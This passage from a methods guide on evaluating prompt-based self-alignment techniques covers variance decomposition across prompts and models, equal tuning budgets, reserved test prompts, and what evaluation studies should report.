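The "method × model" term is how much more the method helps one model than another, and the "prompt × model" term is how well a particular prompt suits a particular model. A study that ports only one prompt per method cannot separate the two, because any change in the method's result is also a change in that prompt's result. With several prompts per method, the average across prompts shows how the method's effect changes between models, and the differences around that average show how much the fit between prompt and model matters.

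Researchers usually estimate these terms with a mixed model, a regression that treats the tested questions and prompts as samples from larger sets. It gives a variance for each term, which shows where most of the uncertainty comes from and which part of the study to enlarge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends a small crossed pilot study for this purpose. For one model at one temperature, the formula for the error in an average score comes down to

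variance = σ²(question)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(question × prompt)/(N × V) + σ²(repeat)/(N × V × R),

where N is the number of questions, V the number of prompts and R the number of repeats. Adding questions leaves the prompt term σ²(prompt)/V unchanged. Suppose that accuracy is 70%, that prompts have a standard deviation of four points, and that the budget covers 2,000 answers. With one prompt and 2,000 questions, the standard error is 4.1 points. With ten prompts and 200 different questions for each, it is 1.6.

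*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives the smallest difference between two systems that a test can reliably detect as roughly 1.96 × √2 times the standard error. By this formula, the one-prompt test would detect differences of about 11 points or more, and the ten-prompt test about 4.5 or more. Only the ten-prompt test would reliably detect the +6 in the worked port, and neither test would reliably detect the +2.

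If each combination of model, prompt and question runs only once, random variation between runs can't be distinguished from a real interaction among the three. *Ask Which, Not How Good* therefore runs each combination three times. In Mehta's tests, 42% of the combinations of model, task, question and format produced more than one answer over five runs. A few repeats are usually enough, because further repeats reduce only the last term of the formula.

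### How much the prompt contributes

Studies that divide the variance this way attribute different shares of it to the prompt. When Messing had three judge models assess the safety of 141 answers, the wording of the judge prompt alone accounted for under 0.5% of the variance, the choice of judge for 44%, and the interaction between judge and prompt for 12%. On MMLU, all terms involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also reports a small share for prompts, including their interaction with the model.

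By contrast, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and finds that the wrapper text around each question matters far more than the question itself. With one wrapper, reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding unlimited questions would have raised it only to 0.021, while adding unlimited wrappers would have raised it to 0.541.

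The studies probably disagree partly because they vary different things. Messing requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same answer format and recommends treating a change of format as a separate factor. If wording accounts for only a small share of the variation in that design, that is weak evidence about ports, which nearly always change the template and often the format too. A pilot study for a port should therefore include the changes that the port will make.

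The same paper on probes also shows that treating combinations of prompt parts as independent prompts can inflate a reliability estimate. Its 36 wrappers combined six versions of one part with six of another. Reliability was 0.629 when the wrappers were analysed as independent, but 0.257 when the analysis accounted for their shared parts. Similarly, a study that combines three critique prompts with three revision prompts has nine pipelines but has sampled only three prompts of each kind.

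Crossing is feasible, but the number of model calls rises quickly for pipelines with many steps. With four rounds of critique and revision, each question takes nine calls. Two models, ten prompt sets and 200 questions then need 36,000 calls for the method and 4,000 for a single-step baseline, not counting grading. Messing's figures suggest adding only a few prompts and judges. Compared with one prompt and one judge, three of each would have cut the standard error of the safety test by 49% at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would have cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost.

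### Equal tuning budgets

Researchers comparing a tuned method with a tuned baseline have to decide what counts as equal tuning. Suppose the method is a pipeline that makes nine model calls per question and the baseline makes one. Giving both the same number of calls lets the baseline try nine times as many prompts, while having both try the same number of prompts means the pipeline uses nine times as much computation. Neither rule is clearly fairer, so it is best to state which one was used and, where possible, report results under both.

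*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a tuned system's score at budget B as its expected score on new questions when it uses the prompt that the tuning program returns with that budget. This measures the whole tuning procedure rather than a single prompt that happened to score well. Plotting the score at several budgets shows whether the method still beats the baseline when both get more tuning.

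The SIREN study tuned prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. When the best prompt was scored on the same questions used to choose it, its score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the study's reference value. On the law questions with random search, this practice correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 15 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN, the study's own method.

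These figures probably exaggerate the harm from selection. SIREN averages over a shortlist of prompts and gives higher-scoring ones more weight, but at its standard setting a prompt that scores ten points higher gets only about 11% more weight. The reference value uses the same weights, so it is close to a plain average of the shortlist, and a truly better prompt would score above it even without luck. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the differences partly reflect the choice of reporting rule.

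The budget should also include human labels. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested how well researchers could choose prompts with only five labelled examples. Nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era completed facts such as a person's birthplace, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind of fact. Standard statistical methods for choosing the prompt closed only 20% to 40% of the performance gap between the average prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt had only about a 56% chance of beating the average.

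Some of the remaining gap may be due to chance, since the "best" prompt was the one with the highest measured accuracy, and picking the top score favors prompts that got lucky. The result still matters for self-alignment, which is meant to need few human labels. If a team re-tunes a critique prompt for a new model using thousands of human ratings, its results show how well the method works with those ratings, and it may work much worse without them.

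With a fixed budget, researchers must also choose between trying more prompts and measuring each one more accurately. After 1,000 scored answers in Hu and Tang's experiment, GEPA had found only three candidate prompts when it used 256 validation questions. With 16 questions, it had made ten times as many attempts at improvement. The real gains were similar, but estimates of them from the smaller set were far less accurate. A small set can therefore be acceptable for the search if researchers measure the result on a larger set that the search did not use.

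Studies that compare optimisers don't always give them equal budgets. Lesort and colleagues ran each optimiser at its recommended settings and say that their comparison reflects ordinary use, not equal computation. Tuning by hand is even harder to measure, because researchers seldom record how many versions they tried. A dated log of every version, with the model it ran on, would at least let readers see whether the prompt was tuned for much longer on the source model than on the target.

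### Keeping questions, prompts and models in reserve

Testing on new questions guards against prompts that are overfit to the test set, but researchers can also overfit a method to the prompts they test it with. They risk this whenever they adjust a critique procedure while tracking its average score over, say, ten prompts. They can estimate the procedure's performance more fairly by setting aside a few prompts and running them only once the procedure is final. These prompts need new wordings and layouts, because small edits of the old ones would probably work well with the procedure for the same reasons.

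Testing on new questions of the same kind can fail to show that a gain is narrow. In the chess study, prompts tuned on puzzles raised several models' accuracy on new puzzles, but when the models used those prompts to play against a chess program, the average quality of their moves did not improve significantly. A critique prompt tuned on single requests about weapons and fraud could also fail in longer conversations or on other kinds of harm, so the reserved test set should include both.

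Claims about models in general also need to be tested on models that were not used to design the study. Vera Zúñiga first tested the effect of prefixes on two instruction-tuned models, and all 18 results went in the same direction, but two of the next seven models did not fit this pattern. A port from one source to one target supports a conclusion about those two models only. Each additional model adds work because it needs its own tuned baseline and re-tuned port, but a study can choose its prompts and analysis on two or three models and then run the finished design once on several others.

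### Prompts that make the data and prompts that test the model

When self-alignment ends with training, prompts affect the result at two stages. Data prompts produce the critiques, revisions and grades that the model learns from, and test prompts present questions to the trained model. Testing one trained model with 50 test prompts shows how consistent it is across those prompts, but not whether a different critique prompt would have produced a better or worse model.

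Varying both sets of prompts together doesn't solve this, because models tend to do better in the format they were trained in. Lyu and colleagues' maths scores showed this, and Mizrahi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models do better on instructions seen in training than on paraphrases of them. The invented scores below are for two models trained on data in different formats, each tested in both formats.

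| Format of the training data | Tested in format A | Tested in format B |
|---|---|---|
| Format A | 74 | 66 |
| Format B | 63 | 71 |

A study that tests only in the training format would report an average of 72.5. The average in the other format is 64.5, which is closer to what users would get if their software formats requests differently. Only a design that tests all four combinations shows both averages.

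For trained models, the effect is therefore an average over data prompts d and test prompts t:

effect(M) = average of A(M_d, t) for the method − average of A(M_d, t) for the baseline,

where M_d is model M after training on data made with prompt d. The baseline needs training too, for example on answers that the model wrote with the principles already in its first prompt.

Each new data prompt requires at least one more training run, and measuring how much training varies by chance requires repeated runs on the same data. A study with three data prompts and two runs per prompt, for both the method and the baseline, needs 12 trained models. Testing each model with ten prompts takes 120 evaluations, which will usually need less compute than the training.

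A team without the resources for this could mix outputs from several data prompts into one training set. The result would depend less on any single prompt, but the team could no longer measure how much the data prompts matter.

If a study uses the same judge prompt to grade the training answers and the final test, the model has learned to satisfy that prompt, including its biases. The test therefore needs a differently worded judge prompt and preferably a different judge model. Human ratings of a sample would show whether the two judges share a bias.

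### What to report

A study should report results for the verbatim port and the re-tuned port together, since the transfer gap is the difference between them. The table lists what else a reader needs to interpret these results.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Scores of an untuned and an equally tuned baseline | Separates the method's gain from the gain due to tuning |
| Number of prompts tried, calls, tokens and human labels, for each model and method | Shows whether tuning was equal and how much inflation to expect |
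| Scores on fresh questions, with standard errors | Removes the inflation from choosing the best prompt |
| The score of every prompt, as well as the average | Shows the spread and lets others calculate a different summary |
| Parse failures for each model, method and prompt | Shows where the extraction program may be causing a difference |
| Exact input tokens, decoding settings and model version | Lets others repeat the run and find template errors |

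Mehta recommends that benchmarks report the format, the number of prompt tokens, the share of readable answers, and the range of scores with its uncertainty. To keep length from affecting the comparison between formats, Mehta padded the prompts with spaces and then counted the tokens in each. The counts still differed, typically by about 4%, because tokenizers split spaces differently. The effect of format was practically the same when only prompts with closely matched counts were compared, so length did not explain it.

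Saving the sequence of token IDs for one example per condition takes almost no space and would show a duplicated start token, a default system prompt or a marker split into ordinary text. A token count alone can miss template errors, because a missing end-of-turn token and an added space can leave the total unchanged.

When some outputs can't be parsed, a study should report both the score with those outputs counted as wrong and the score among readable outputs. The score among readable outputs can mislead on its own, because models may break the format most often on the hardest questions. Publishing the raw outputs lets other researchers apply a better extraction program later without running the models again.

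With closed models, a researcher can record only the text that was sent and the date. Mizrahi and colleagues left these models out of their main tests partly because providers reportedly alter prompts without disclosing it, for example by adding instructions or sending requests to a different model. Running a few fixed control questions at the start and end of the experiment would reveal at least the larger changes on the provider's side.
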